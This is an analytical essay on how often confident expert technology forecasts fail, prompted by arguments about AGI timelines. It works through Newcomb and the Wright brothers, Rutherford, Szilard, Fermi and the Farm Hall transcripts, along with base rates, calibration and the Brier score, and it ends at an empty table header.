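# Confident technology forecasts made without inside information: how often they fail, and how confident outsiders can be

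## The argument from past surprises and what would test it

Eminent people have often been confident that an invention was impossible, or generations away, shortly before somebody built it. Scientists dismissed aeroplanes, nuclear power and space flight in this way. Forecasters have also made the opposite mistake, promising a device within ten or twenty years that did not come.

Writers on artificial intelligence and global catastrophe have generalized from the mistaken dismissals. They argue that people outside the leading project cannot tell whether a breakthrough is close, and so should not be sure that it is far off. A breakthrough is the first working demonstration of a capability that was previously absent or in dispute. A timeline prediction is a claim about when a breakthrough will happen, or that it will not happen before some date. An insider has privileged information, meaning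 knowledge of a project's unpublished results, methods or plans. Everyone else is an outsider, including experts in the same field.

### Peak knowledge and the sense of difficulty

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave the argument its best-known form in his 2017 essay "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence". (Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities. The fire alarm would be a sign, accepted by everyone, that AGI is approaching, and Yudkowsky expected none.) He argues that only one group has to succeed, so the date of a breakthrough depends on what the best-informed people in the world know, while the typical specialist has only average knowledge. Specialists who are asked for a date rely on their own sense of how hard the problem is. That sense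 amounts to "I do not see how to do it", and it stays the same until the missing method turns up. A specialist can therefore sincerely say "fifty years" both fifty years before the event and two years before it. Yudkowsky adds that tools improve in the meantime, so the labour a task takes today is a poor measure of what it will take when someone finally does it.

Evidence shifts belief between two hypotheses only to the extent that it is more likely under one than under the other. Suppose, with invented figures, that 95 in 100 outside specialists see no way forward when the breakthrough is fifty years off, and 90 in 100 when it is two years off. Hearing one of them say "I see no way" multiplies the odds of fifty years against two by 95/90, or about 1.06, so the listener learns almost nothing about the date.

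But the listener has not learned that the breakthrough is near, either. Yudkowsky grants that when powered flight was decades away, people said so, but he denies that outsiders can usually time a breakthrough more than a year or two ahead. This counts against a confident "within ten years" as much as against a confident "not for fifty years". An outsider who sets aside the specialists' testimony has to rely on other evidence, such as how often technologies of that kind have arrived within a given period.

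An unchanging forecast doesn't prove a mistake either. Someone rolling a twenty-sided die until a one comes up should expect before every roll, including the last, to need twenty more on average. The chance of a one in the next two rolls is always 1 − 0.95², or about 10%. If breakthroughs behaved like this, with one roll a year, a forecaster who kept saying "ten per cent within two years" would be doing as well as anybody could. A forecaster who kept saying "certainly not within two years" would be wrong to be certain, but would look right nearly all the time.

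Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, put the case more cautiously in *The Precipice* (2020), a book about threats to humanity's survival. In a passage quoted in *Failures in technology forecasting* (Aird, 2020), he writes that confident denunciations by eminent scientists are a reason to doubt a technology, "but not to bet our lives against it", because the scientists' track record is not good enough. Yudkowsky and Ord draw on the same few cases. Wilbur Wright recalled saying, two years before he flew, that human flight was fifty years away. Ernest Rutherford called atomic energy "moonshine" in 1933, though in the wording that Badash (1986) gives, he limited the claim to present means and present knowledge. Enrico Fermi thought a nuclear chain reaction a "remote possibility" four years before he ran one.

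The examples of Wright and Fermi are awkward for the argument. They suggest that outsiders forecast even worse than the people who went on to build the technology, but also that inside knowledge apparently helped little two or three years ahead. Yudkowsky answers that Fermi no longer had such doubts three months before his reactor ran, since by then he knew everything known within the project. If this explanation is right, tests should show that insiders forecast better than outsiders, with most of their advantage appearing shortly before the technology arrives.

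*When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, a more recent retelling on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, draws a somewhat different lesson from Fermi. It says that a first intuition, even a renowned expert's, is a bad guide to drastic change. More information might not correct this failure of judgement. The criticism is also much older than the debate about AI.

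### Clarke's failures of nerve and of imagination

The science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke, in *Profiles of the Future* (1962), divided mistaken dismissals into two classes. In a failure of nerve, the forecaster has all the relevant facts but cannot see, or will not accept, what they imply. In a failure of imagination, he reasons correctly from the known facts but makes no allowance for the decisive fact, which is still undiscovered.

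Most of Clarke's examples of failures of nerve come from astronomers. J. W. Campbell of the University of Alberta calculated in 1941 that a rocket would need a take-off weight of a million tons to carry one pound to the Moon and back. Clarke put the figure at very roughly one ton with the technology of the early 1960s. Campbell's mathematics was faultless, but he had assumed a wasteful path and an acceleration so gentle that the rocket would burn most of its fuel at low altitude working against gravity. The Smithsonian Institution had published better results years earlier, in a paper by the American rocket pioneer Robert Goddard.

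Clarke illustrates the failure of imagination with the philosopher Auguste Comte, who declared in 1835 that astronomers could never learn the chemical composition of the stars. The spectroscope, which is used to determine composition from light, proved him wrong within decades. Clarke does not blame Comte, because nobody could have imagined the instrument. Clarke puts Rutherford in the same class because in 1933 no physicist knew of a nuclear reaction that released more energy than it took to start.

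Clarke drew a law from these cases. In its 1962 wording, quoted in SF Encyclopedia's *Clarke's Laws*, a distinguished but elderly scientist who calls something possible is almost certainly right, and one who calls it impossible "is very probably wrong". For physics, he defined elderly as over thirty. The law is half a joke, but "very probably" is still a claim about frequency, and Clarke had not counted how often such scientists were wrong. In 1977 Isaac Asimov proposed a corollary that when the lay public fervently supports an idea the elderly scientists denounce, the scientists are probably right. Asimov had pseudoscience in mind, where scientists correctly dismiss hundreds of ideas and nobody keeps a record of the dismissals.

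Neither class matches the failure that Yudkowsky describes. The peak-knowledge argument concerns existing facts that only a few people know. Campbell could have found what he needed in a library, and no insider could have told Comte about the spectroscope because it had not been invented. Clarke's examples therefore support the argument less than their frequent appearance beside it suggests. Clarke also was not trying to predict dates. The book's introduction, which Arsov (2025) reproduces in *Quotes*, states his concern as "with what, not with when".

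### Four levels of access

A plain division into insiders and outsiders is too coarse for many historical cases. It helps to separate four levels of access to a project:

1. Project members, who know the results, the methods and the setbacks.
2. Officials and experts with partial access, who know that the project exists, or know one piece of it.
3. Experts in the field without access, who know the published science.
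4. The general public, who know what the press reports.

Project members and people with partial access count as insiders, though often to very different degrees, depending on what they know. Rank or employment can be a poor guide to that. Aird points out that most of the people who worked on the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme to build the atomic bomb, did not know its purpose. Vice President Harry Truman learned of the project only when he became President, whereas Soviet leaders already knew of it.

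People with inside knowledge of one project may also know little about another. Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, knew all about the atomic bomb in May 1945, when he told the House of Lords that a very long-range rocket would have to be more than 90% fuel. He was right about the fuel, but he let his listeners conclude that such a rocket would be useless. That December Vannevar Bush, who had directed American wartime science, told a Senate committee that an accurate 3,000-mile rocket with an atomic warhead was "impossible for many years". By Clarke's reckoning the bomb weighed five tons, so the rocket would have to weigh about 200 tons, compared with 14 for the German V-2, the largest rocket of the day. Soviet engineers faced the same weight requirement and built the 200-ton rocket. Bush had sound inside knowledge of the warhead but did not know what another country would be willing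 to attempt.

### Base rates, calibration and the Brier score

Testing Ord's appeal to a track record and Clarke's "very probably" requires counting how often confident forecasts fail. An invented example can illustrate the three measures that forecasting researchers use most. In it, forecasters make a hundred predictions, each that a different technology will not appear within twenty years, and ten of the technologies do appear.

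The base rate of error is the share of all predictions of a stated kind that turned out wrong. If 10 of 100 predictions were wrong, the rate is 10%. The rate depends on the reference class, which is the set of past cases counted. If 50 of those 100 predictions correctly said that levitation, telepathy and the like would not arrive, leaving them out means that 10 of the remaining 50 were wrong, or 20%.

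Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Ten of the hundred technologies appeared, so forecasters who gave each a 10% chance were well calibrated, while those who gave each a 1% chance, and so expected only one to appear, were badly overconfident. A single forecast can't show whether a forecaster is well calibrated. Fermi, pressed to say what he meant by a remote possibility, said 10%, and Aird observes that this may simply have been the one time in ten when such an event occurs. Finding out would take a larger set of Fermi's predictions, chosen without regard to how they came out. The predictions would also need numbers and dates. Bush's "many years" turned out to be about twelve, and the phrase is too vague to tell whether he was wrong.

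The Brier score, after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, grades probabilities and outcomes together. For each forecast, subtract the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not) from the stated probability, square the difference, and average over all N forecasts:

B = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

A perfect Brier score is 0, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. In the example, those who said 10% throughout score (10 × 0.9² + 90 × 0.1²)/100 = 0.090. Those who said 1% throughout score (10 × 0.99² + 90 × 0.01²)/100 = 0.098. The overconfident forecasters put the chance at a tenth of its true size but scored less than 0.01 worse. Forecasters can therefore make the error that worries Ord and still get a respectable Brier score on rare events, so calibration at low probabilities should be checked separately.

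### Which predictions people remember

Every timeline prediction with a cut-off date falls into one of four cells. Clarke's own forecasts help to fill them, because he published many and was candid about the misses. In a novel of 1947 he had the first rocket hit the Moon in 1959, which is when it happened. In an article on life in 2001, written about 1970, Clarke expected that within a couple of decades families would buy a machine that stored a month's dehydrated meals and cooked them at the turn of a dial. With twenty years as the cut-off, the table looks like this:

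| | Appeared within twenty years | Did not appear within twenty years |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted within twenty years | Right: Clarke's Moon rocket (1947) | Wrong: Clarke's kitchen machine (about 1970) |
| Predicted later than that, or never | Wrong: the astronomer Richard Woolley, who called space travel "utter bilge" in 1956, a year before Sputnik | Right: the chemist A. W. Bickerton, who called a Moon shot "basically impossible" in 1926 |

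Popular lists of bad predictions draw almost entirely on Woolley's cell, the dismissals that proved wrong. *Poor Predictions about Technology*, a typical web page of this kind, attributes to Thomas Watson of IBM a 1943 forecast of a world market for "maybe five computers", and to the head of Digital Equipment a 1977 claim that no one had any reason to want a computer at home. Such lists omit failed promises and correct forecasts of either kind. Without the correct dismissals, no one can calculate how often dismissals fail. Several of the best-known examples are also not predictions of when a technology would arrive. Watson and the head of Digital Equipment were talking about demand, and the IBM engineer who asked in 1968 what the microchip was good for was talking about a device that already existed.

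Bickerton's place in the table may look generous, because his physics was wrong. He assumed in effect that the fuel itself had to escape the Earth, when only the payload does. Yet the first probe reached the Moon 33 years after he wrote, so anyone who had concluded from his argument only that it would not happen within twenty years would have been right. The same is true of Campbell, who wrote 28 years before the Apollo landing, and of an earlier verdict of Woolley's, a 1936 review in *Nature* that dismissed rocket flight as "essentially impracticable" 21 years before Sputnik. Clarke counts all of these as failures because they were wrong about what was possible, but they were right about timing at the twenty-year cut-off.

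Some of the famous lines are also fiction. The best known is "Everything that can be invented has been invented", usually credited to Charles Duell, the US Commissioner of Patents in 1899. Sass, a General Electric librarian who looked into the story, found that a historian had investigated it in the 1940s, and treats it as a myth. O'Toole (2023), in *Anecdote Origin*, reports no significant evidence that either Duell or an earlier commissioner, Henry Ellsworth, said it. The line does appear as a joke in an 1899 issue of the humour magazine *Punch*. Clarke liked to tell of a committee that refused to fund Gutenberg's printing press because hardly anybody could read, but he admitted that the story was perhaps apocryphal. When Aird spot-checked two quotations from a list of people who had called flight impossible, one held up and the other led only to inspirational web pages that gave no source.

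Even a complete and accurate list of surprises would show only how often breakthroughs surprised outsiders, not how often confident outsiders were wrong, and the argument tends to confuse the two. In the earlier example, ten of the hundred predictions of "not within twenty years" failed. If twelve breakthroughs occurred in that period altogether, outsiders had confidently ruled out ten of them, or 83%. But those ten failed predictions were only 10% of the confident dismissals.

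A discovery can surprise people without anyone having made a wrong prediction about it. Clarke listed discoveries that, as far as he knew, nobody had foreseen much in advance, among them X-rays, the transistor and nuclear energy. Before 1895 no physicist had declared X-rays impossible, because none had thought of them. He also listed things people had long expected, which included automobiles and flying machines as well as levitation, teleportation and immortality. A government that wants to know whether it will get any warning of the next breakthrough should care about the 83%, but an outsider deciding how far to trust the words "not for twenty years" needs the 10%, or whatever the true figure is. That figure cannot be estimated from a collection of striking failures. Aird judges that people looking for such failures would have been almost as likely to find their four cases if experts were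 right 99% of the time as if they were right 1% of the time.

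## Powered flight and nuclear fission

The argument from past surprises relies mostly on two inventions, the aeroplane and the release of nuclear energy. A few famous cases cannot establish an error rate, but each can still show whether the forecaster was wrong and whether inside information would have corrected the forecast.

### Newcomb's case against the flying machine

The astronomer Simon Newcomb was among the most honoured American scientists of his day, and editors deferred to him on questions of physics. In *Is the Airship Coming?* (*McClure's Magazine*, September 1901), he reasoned that unless somebody learned to control gravity, an aircraft must either float like a balloon or be held up by wings. He ruled out balloons for ordinary traffic because one would need a thousand times the bulk of a train carrying the same load.

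Newcomb used a law of scale to argue against winged flying machines. If one machine is twice as large as another of the same design in every dimension, it weighs eight times as much, because weight grows with the cube of the dimensions. Wing surface grows only with the square, so the larger machine has four times the wing. Its engine gives more than four times the power but less than eight times. Newcomb concluded that the larger machine is always at a disadvantage and that the smallest possible machine would be the first to fly. He expected it to be a watchmaker's work and to carry nothing heavier than an insect. Carrying a man, he thought, would take "some new metal or some new force".

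The law of scale is correct, but it does not set a limit on size. The lift on a wing is

L = ½ρv²SC

where ρ is the density of the air, v the speed, S the wing area and C a number that depends on the wing's shape and angle. If each square metre of wing has to carry twice the weight, the machine must fly √2 times as fast, or about 41% faster. The limit then depends on how much power an engine delivers for its weight and how strong a light frame can be. Newcomb gave no figures for any engine or frame of his time.

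He specified a metal sheet twenty metres square and a millimetre thick, as stiff as a board and weighing no more than a ton. Its volume would be 0.4 cubic metres, so the metal's density could be at most 2.5 tons per cubic metre, slightly below that of aluminium. Aluminium was therefore almost light enough, but a sheet that thin would not be stiff enough. Wilbur and Orville Wright, two bicycle makers, got the stiffness they needed by bracing a pair of cloth-covered wings with wooden struts and wire. Their wings also had an area of only about 47 square metres, compared with 400 for his sheet. Their 1903 machine carried 62 pounds per horsepower at 30 miles an hour, so its 750 pounds needed only about 12 horsepower.

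In 1901 Simon Newcomb predicted that the first successful flying machine would be made by a watchmaker and carry nothing heavier than an insect. Evidence against this was already in print. In 1896 Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, had flown an unmanned steam-driven model of about 25 pounds for more than half a mile. Alexander Graham Bell watched the flight and published an account.

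Newcomb wrote about flight again in *The Independent* on 22 October 1903. *The Prospects for Flying*, a newspaper summary of the article, shows that he repeated the argument from scale. He also argued that landing would be difficult, in a passage that Futility Closet's *Second Thoughts* (2024) quotes at length. He reasoned that only speed holds the machine up, so the pilot begins to fall when he slows down and is "a dead mass" once he stops. Pilots had already been landing gliders for more than a decade. The Wrights had glided 389 feet in August 1901, and Wilbur described their experiments to the Western Society of Engineers that autumn.

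Newcomb was less absolute than the usual quotations suggest. Today in Science History reproduces a line from his 1903 article in which he thought it quite likely that the twentieth century would find the natural forces needed to fly between continents. In his 1901 article he had declined to give a plain yes or no. He claimed that nobody could build a man-carrying machine from known materials and known engines. He gave no date, but the Wrights' first success refuted the claim, because their machine used spruce, muslin, wire and a petrol engine. They flew it 27 months after the first article and eight weeks after the second.

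He did not readily change his mind. Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight* quotes him as considering it fully demonstrated that "no possible combination of known substances" and machines would let men fly long distances. The Dominion's *The Limits of Flight* (1908) reports that he still doubted aviation's practical progress in September 1908, when Wilbur Wright was flying before crowds in France.

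### The *New York Times* and the wrong project

Langley had meanwhile built a full-sized machine with money from the War Department. On 7 October 1903 it fell into the Potomac with his assistant Charles Manly aboard. Two days later a *New York Times* editorial, *Flying Machines Which Do Not Fly*, suggested that a bird with rudimentary wings might need a thousand years to fly well, and one with no wings ten thousand. Mathematicians and mechanics working together might then produce a working flying machine in "from one million to ten million years". The Experimental Aircraft Association's *365,249,931 Days Ahead of Schedule* points out that it took another 69 days.

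The figure was a joke, in a piece that also suggested Manly had worn his cork jacket to keep warm in the upper atmosphere. But its writer seriously thought that workshops could not build any flying machine except a balloon precisely enough to work, and that people could put their effort to better use elsewhere. Langley's machine crashed again on 8 December. Futility Closet's *Pie in the Sky* (2011) quotes a *Times* editorial of 10 December, a week before the Wrights flew, that urged him to stop wasting his time and money on airship experiments.

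The *Times* was right about Langley, since his machine never carried a man in his lifetime. But its editors mistook the best-funded and most eminent project for the leading one. This supports Yudkowsky's point about peak knowledge, and it also suggests that outsiders may not only lack the leading project's results but also not know which project is leading.

### Four years of disbelief

On 17 December 1903 the Wrights made four powered flights near Kitty Hawk, North Carolina, before five onlookers. The longest covered 852 feet in 59 seconds. Orville's telegram to their father that afternoon included the words "inform press", but the brothers refused to let the telegraph operator in Norfolk tell a reporter because they wanted the news to come from Dayton. He told one anyway. The next morning the Norfolk *Virginian-Pilot* described a three-mile flight by a machine with a lifting propeller underneath.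 Its reporter had offered the story to 21 other newspapers. Five bought it, and two printed it that day.

In Dayton, the Wrights' brother Lorin took the news to Frank Tunison, the local Associated Press representative. The telegram mistakenly gave the longest flight as 57 seconds instead of 59, and Tunison remarked that 57 minutes might have been a news item. The Wrights then wrote a statement correcting the published accounts, and many Associated Press papers printed it on 6 January 1904, making the facts public within three weeks of the flights.

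In May 1904 the Wright brothers invited reporters from Dayton and Cincinnati to see their new machine at Huffman Prairie, a cow pasture outside Dayton. About a dozen came. The wind dropped and the engine misfired. On the second day the machine flew less than sixty feet, and none of the reporters returned. The brothers kept flying there for two seasons, beside a tram line and two roads. They completed their first full circle on 20 September 1904. On 5 October 1905 they flew 24 miles in 38 minutes and landed only because the fuel ran out.

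Passengers who had seen the Wright brothers' machine from the tram went to the *Dayton Daily News* to ask why the paper had not reported it. "We just didn't believe it," its city editor, Dan Kumler, explained many years later. Luther Beard of the *Dayton Journal* sometimes rode the same tram as the brothers and asked whether they had done anything of interest. When Orville told him that one of them had flown for nearly five minutes, Beard judged that circling a field wasn't news. Many people, including editors, thought Alberto Santos-Dumont had already done as much over Paris, because they did not distinguish his airship, which had a gas bag, from a heavier-than-air machine.

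Secrecy explains little of this. Anyone in Dayton could have joined the group with partial access by paying a tram fare. The few people who knew and believed were the brothers' mechanic, some neighbours, a dealer in beekeeping supplies named A. I. Root, and the engineer Octave Chanute, who had visited their camps and advised them.

Chanute reported the success to fellow scientists within days, and then in The Popular Science Monthly (1904). He had good information and was right about the flight, but he was wrong about what would follow. He wrote that the machines should not be thought of as commercial carriers, and doubted that they would ever usefully carry explosives.

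After October 1905 the brothers did become secretive. According to The Henry Ford's *The Wrights*, they feared that rivals would copy designs they had not yet patented, and they stopped flying for nearly three years. American Heritage also mentions spies and frustration with officials. The US War Department had turned down their approaches in 1905. The brothers wanted a signed contract before showing the machine, but buyers wanted to see it first.

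In January 1906 *Scientific American* published a sceptical article about the Wright brothers headed "The Wright Aeroplane and its Fabled Performance", which Historic Wings reused as a title in 2016. The magazine's main argument was that enterprising American reporters would not have missed such flights. But the press was silent because editors did not believe the reports, so the magazine was treating their disbelief as evidence against the flights. The inference was still reasonable in form, since a resourceful press probably would have reported a marvel it knew about. In February the Paris edition of the *New York Herald* wrote that the brothers were "either fliers or liars".

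*Scientific American* then wrote to the witnesses the Wrights had named, which the Dayton papers had not done. In April 1906 it printed their replies and accepted the claims, without needing a demonstration or any technical secret.

French opinion was divided. Historic Wings describes people across the Atlantic who believed the Wrights and invited them over. Some of them had partial access to inside information. Dayton History Books recounts that Ferdinand Ferber, a French army captain, had corresponded with Chanute since 1901, and that a talk by Chanute revived French interest in flying machines. Ernest Archdeacon, a leading member of the Aéro-Club de France, grew more sceptical. In November 1907 he described the claim that the Wrights had flown first as one "which I more and more doubt", as translated in an editor's note in *Octave Chanute to Wilbur Wright*.

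The two sides had also made very different forecasts of how soon others would match the Wrights. In *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute*, a letter of 1 January 1908, Wright recalled that two years earlier Archdeacon, Santos-Dumont and Ferber had predicted that France would surpass the Wrights within three months. He held to his own prediction that an independent solution would take at least five years. Twelve days after his letter, Henri Farman flew a one-kilometre circuit near Paris, and by October 1908 he could stay up longer than the Wrights had in 1905. The three-month forecast was much too short, and Wilbur's five years looks too long, though he could have answered that the French had learned from Chanute and were not independent. Knowing his own machine did not help Wilbur judge how fast his rivals were improving.

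The doubts ended in 1908. After the semi-public flights at Kitty Hawk that May, *Scientific American* wrote that there could be "no further doubt", according to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission. On 8 August Wilbur flew at a racecourse near Le Mans. Archdeacon, who was in the stands, had been sure that he would fail, according to Dayton History Books. *Pushing the Envelope* reports that Wilbur then set out to prove that the brothers were not "bleuffers" and took the record for distance and duration on 21 September.

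The disclosure lag, the time until outsiders learn of a breakthrough and believe it, depends on which outsiders are meant:

| Outsiders | Date | Time since 17 December 1903 |
|---|---|---|
| Newspaper readers willing to trust the Wrights' own statement | 6 January 1904 | 20 days |
| *Scientific American*, after writing to witnesses | April 1906 | 2.3 years |
| *Scientific American*, after the Kitty Hawk flights of 1908 | 23 May 1908 | 4.4 years |
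| French sceptics at Le Mans | 8 August 1908 | 4.6 years |

The longest of these lags is 1,696 days. For the first 658 days (39%), up to the 24-mile flight of October 1905, the brothers were issuing statements and flying in an open field. For the remaining 1,038 days (61%), they kept the machine out of view. Secrecy can account for at most some of those 1,038 days, since the witnesses were available throughout.

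### Wilbur Wright's "fifty years"

Yudkowsky and Ord take from this history Wilbur's statement in 1901 that men would not fly for fifty years, rather than Newcomb's forecast or a newspaper's. Michael Aird objects in *Failures in technology forecasting* that the only evidence for this statement is a speech Wilbur made to the Aéro-Club de France in 1908. Wilbur may have invented the story to make the achievement look greater, his memory may have embellished it, or he may have said it in a moment of frustration without meaning it as an estimate. Even if he did mean it, he said it once, in private, during years of work, so it is weak evidence of how far to trust forecasts that experts publish.

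The remark also survives in other versions. Mississippi State University's *Not within a Thousand Years* quotes Wilbur's written recollection that he had predicted men would fly, but not "within our lifetime". Orville remembered him saying "not within a thousand years". The U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission also gives both versions, and *Flying* dates Wilbur's written account to about a decade after the event. Wilbur was 34 in 1901, so "fifty years" and "not within our lifetime" mean roughly the same thing. The rough agreement between those two accounts makes outright invention less likely. Orville's "thousand years" shows that someone exaggerated when recalling the remark, and it sounds more like exasperation than a forecast.

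The circumstances also suggest that Wilbur spoke out of exasperation. The 1901 glider had produced far less lift than the brothers had expected from the published tables, and they left camp doubting that they would ever resume. At the end of August Chanute invited Wilbur to address the engineers in Chicago. To prepare the speech, Wilbur reviewed all their work, and the brothers were soon measuring lift for themselves. His gloom lasted only a few weeks, so it is weak evidence about what a well-informed person could foresee two years ahead.

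One commenter replied to Aird that everything he had checked was accurate, and that he had no evidence the story meant anything other than what Ord and Yudkowsky took it to mean. Another doubted that the remark was any more flawed than an average expert prediction of the twentieth century, and argued that anyone defending the experts can always find a reason to discount a failed forecast. That is a fair warning, and one protection is to decide what counts as a serious forecast before looking at the outcome. Requiring that the forecaster published the forecast or stood by it would exclude Wilbur's remark however the experiments had turned out.

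### Rutherford's moonshine and Szilard's neutrons

On 11 September 1933, Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told the British Association in Leicester that anyone who looked to the transformation of atoms for a source of power was talking moonshine. Physicists in his laboratory had split lithium nuclei the year before by firing protons at them. Each split released far more energy than the proton had carried in, but nearly all the protons missed, because protons and nuclei are both positively charged and repel each other. Rutherford's judgement was correct for this process, which consumed much more energy than it yielded.

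Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Germany for London, read a report of the speech in *The Times* and was irritated by it. By his own account he was waiting to cross a London street when he thought of using neutrons. James Chadwick had discovered the neutron in Rutherford's own laboratory in 1932. It has no charge, so nuclei do not repel it. If some element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, each of those could release two more, and after n steps there would be

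N = 2ⁿ

neutrons. After 80 steps N is about 1.2 × 10²⁴, roughly the number of atoms in half a kilogram of uranium. The steps can follow one another within a tiny fraction of a second.

Szilard applied for a patent in March 1934 and assigned it to the British Admiralty in 1936 to keep it secret. He therefore held privileged information, but he didn't know which element could sustain a chain reaction, and his experiments failed to find one. On 21 December 1938 he wrote to the Admiralty suggesting that it withdraw the patent.

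That same week in Berlin, the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann were finishing a paper on uranium. They had bombarded it with neutrons and found barium, an element about half as heavy. Lise Meitner and her nephew Otto Frisch worked out over Christmas that the uranium nucleus had split in two, and Frisch named the process fission. Enrico Fermi had split uranium in Rome in 1934, nearly five years before anyone recognized the reaction, but he had taken the products for new, heavier elements. Szilard cabled the Admiralty in January 1939, asking it to disregard his letter.

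Aird has two objections to using Rutherford as an example. First, Ord explains in a footnote that Rutherford's dismissal provoked Szilard into looking for a way round it. Aird thinks a forecast that helps to bring about its own refutation is less surprising than one that an unrelated discovery happens to refute. Second, Ord makes the dismissal look very unlucky by writing that Szilard had his idea the very next morning, but acknowledges in the same footnote that there is some debate about the exact timing and about how much of the puzzle Szilard had solved.

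A commenter replied that this connection makes the experts look worse. Rutherford could hardly have expected his dismissal to set off an important discovery, which shows how unpredictable technology is. If dismissals regularly provoked discoveries, expert confidence would be a sign of danger. Aird partly conceded the point but still expected such cases to be rare among ordinary errors. The provocation also explains less of the nuclear case than either of them allowed, because Szilard's idea led nowhere until Hahn and Strassmann discovered fission, and their discovery owed nothing to Rutherford's speech.

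The other objection is that Rutherford may not have meant what he said. Ord notes in a footnote that Rutherford may have foreseen a weapon and deliberately steered people away from it, a possibility the historian John Jenkin raised in 2011. Ord argues that even so, the public could not trust a leading authority's confident assertions. Aird agrees only where there is reason to suspect a motive for concealment, since a deliberate deception would not show how good Rutherford's judgement was. A commenter who agreed with Ord's critics on little else called this point significant.

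Both are right about different questions. A government relying on Rutherford's words in 1933 would have been misled whatever his motive. But a statement that an expert may not have believed can't be used to measure how often experts misjudge their own field. The suspicion that Rutherford didn't believe what he said is unproven. A simpler reading is that he accurately described the reactions known at the time, and his audience remembered only the word "moonshine".

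### Fermi's ten per cent

By January 1939 Fermi and Szilard were both at Columbia University in New York. News of fission had just arrived, and neither man knew whether a splitting uranium nucleus gave off neutrons, or how many. Szilard wanted physicists to keep quiet about the possibility of a chain reaction. Fermi called that possibility remote, and when their colleague Isidor Rabi asked what he meant, he said ten per cent. Rabi replied that this was "not a remote possibility if it means that we may die of it". The exchange comes from Szilard's later reminiscences, so it is weakly sourced in the same way as Wilbur Wright's fifty-year forecast, though nobody seems to have objected to it for that reason.

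Fermi's figure was the probability that uranium could sustain a chain reaction, given what physicists knew that winter, with no deadline attached. Within about two months Szilard and Walter Zinn in New York, and Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris, had detected the extra neutrons. Fermi worked on the problem from then on, and on 2 December 1942 he ran the first self-sustaining reaction in a pile of uranium and graphite under the stands of a Chicago sports ground.

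Aird thinks Fermi may have been well calibrated and failed mainly at communication, because most people take "remote possibility" to mean a probability far below 10%.

One commenter again saw no evidence against the original reading, but a second said that learning of the 10% figure changed his view of the incident. A third argued that, for strategic purposes, a correct forecast is nearly as bad as an incorrect one if it misleads listeners. If experts say "remote" when they privately believe the chance is 10%, their words still do not help a listener judge what is close. Aird replied that a listener can ask for a number, as Rabi did, but accepted that experts often have reasons not to give one.

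The third commenter also thought the exact number was a distraction. Fermi thought the reaction was probably impossible four years before he ran it, so he lacked most of the information that would have settled the question. That is true, but it doesn't count against his forecast, because nobody had that information and his probability allowed for it. A forecaster who had said 1% would have given the outcome a tenth of the probability that Fermi did. The episode is some evidence that experts cannot foresee breakthroughs four years ahead, but it isn't evidence for the stronger claim that they are overconfident.

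### From the memorandum to Hiroshima

Building a bomb was a different problem from building a working pile. Natural uranium is more than 99% uranium-238, and Niels Bohr had argued in early 1939 that slow neutrons split only the rare isotope uranium-235. Many physicists concluded that a bomb would need an impractical quantity of material. In March 1940 Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, both then in Birmingham, calculated how much pure uranium-235 a bomb would need.

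The answer depends on how volume and surface area grow with size, the same relation Newcomb had used to argue against aeroplanes. Fission produces neutrons throughout the volume of a sphere, and neutrons escape through its surface. Doubling the radius gives eight times the volume but only four times the surface, so above a certain size neutrons are produced faster than they escape and the reaction grows. Frisch and Peierls put this critical mass at about 600 grams, which was too low by a factor of about eighty, since the true figure for a bare sphere is around 50 kilograms. Their practical conclusion still held because an aircraft could carry either amount.

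Neither man had inside information when he did the calculation. As recent refugees from Germany, they were kept out of secret work on radar, and they relied on published physics and their own estimates. Their memorandum became inside information once they sent it to the British government. Much of what insiders knew in 1940 that outsiders did not was the few pages of arithmetic it contained.

The memorandum led to a British programme and helped to persuade the Americans. The United States tested a bomb on 16 July 1945 and dropped one on Hiroshima on 6 August. The public disclosure lag was 978 days, or 2.7 years, if the breakthrough was the Chicago pile, and three weeks if it was the first bomb test. On either count, the closely guarded bomb project took less time to convince the world than the Wright brothers' flights over a cow pasture, because the destruction of Hiroshima left little room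 for doubt.

Aird also questions how many people the bomb surprised, since Britain, Germany and the Soviet Union had programmes of their own. He knew of no clear evidence on whether scientists outside these programmes would have thought a bomb impossible or decades off. He concedes that the informed group was still very small and that the secret wartime project did surprise nearly everybody else.

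### Farm Hall

British intelligence recorded some evidence of the kind Aird lacked. In the summer of 1945 it held ten German nuclear scientists, including Hahn and Werner Heisenberg, at Farm Hall, a country house near Cambridge fitted with hidden microphones. They had worked on the German uranium project but had no inside knowledge of the American one. The German army had handed the work back to civilian researchers in early 1942 because it did not expect a weapon in time to affect the war.

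The officer in charge told Hahn about Hiroshima shortly before dinner on 6 August, and Hahn told the others. In the transcripts, which the British government released in 1992, Heisenberg asks whether the announcement used the word uranium. Told that it did not, he decides that the bomb has nothing to do with atoms. He suggests that some American dilettante has bluffed the authorities, and says, "I don't believe a word of the whole thing." Almost immediately, he concedes that the Allies could have done it if they had spent their whole budget on separating isotopes. Hahn says, "I didn't think it would be possible for another twenty years." The fuller BBC bulletin at nine o'clock persuaded them.

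These remarks are probably sincere, since Heisenberg had laughed a month earlier when another of the scientists wondered aloud whether there were microphones. They are also the clearest example in either history of the error Yudkowsky describes. Hahn had discovered fission and Heisenberg was among the best theorists alive, and both assumed that what seemed too hard to them was too hard for anyone. That evening Heisenberg was still using a rough argument that put the critical mass at about a ton. Within about a week he had done the calculation properly and reached a far smaller figure. Like Frisch and Peierls, he needed no foreign secret to do it, and the news that a bomb existed gave him a reason to.

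The episode is limited evidence about forecasting. Hahn described his earlier view only after the event, and the disbelief lasted only a few hours. These men had also failed to build even a working reactor, so they had a personal reason to think the problem harder than it was.

### Which statements were confident, public, sincere and wrong

A statement has to meet all four conditions to support the claim that confident experts in public misjudge what is close. The well-known ones do so unevenly:

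| Statement | Confident | Public | Sincere | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
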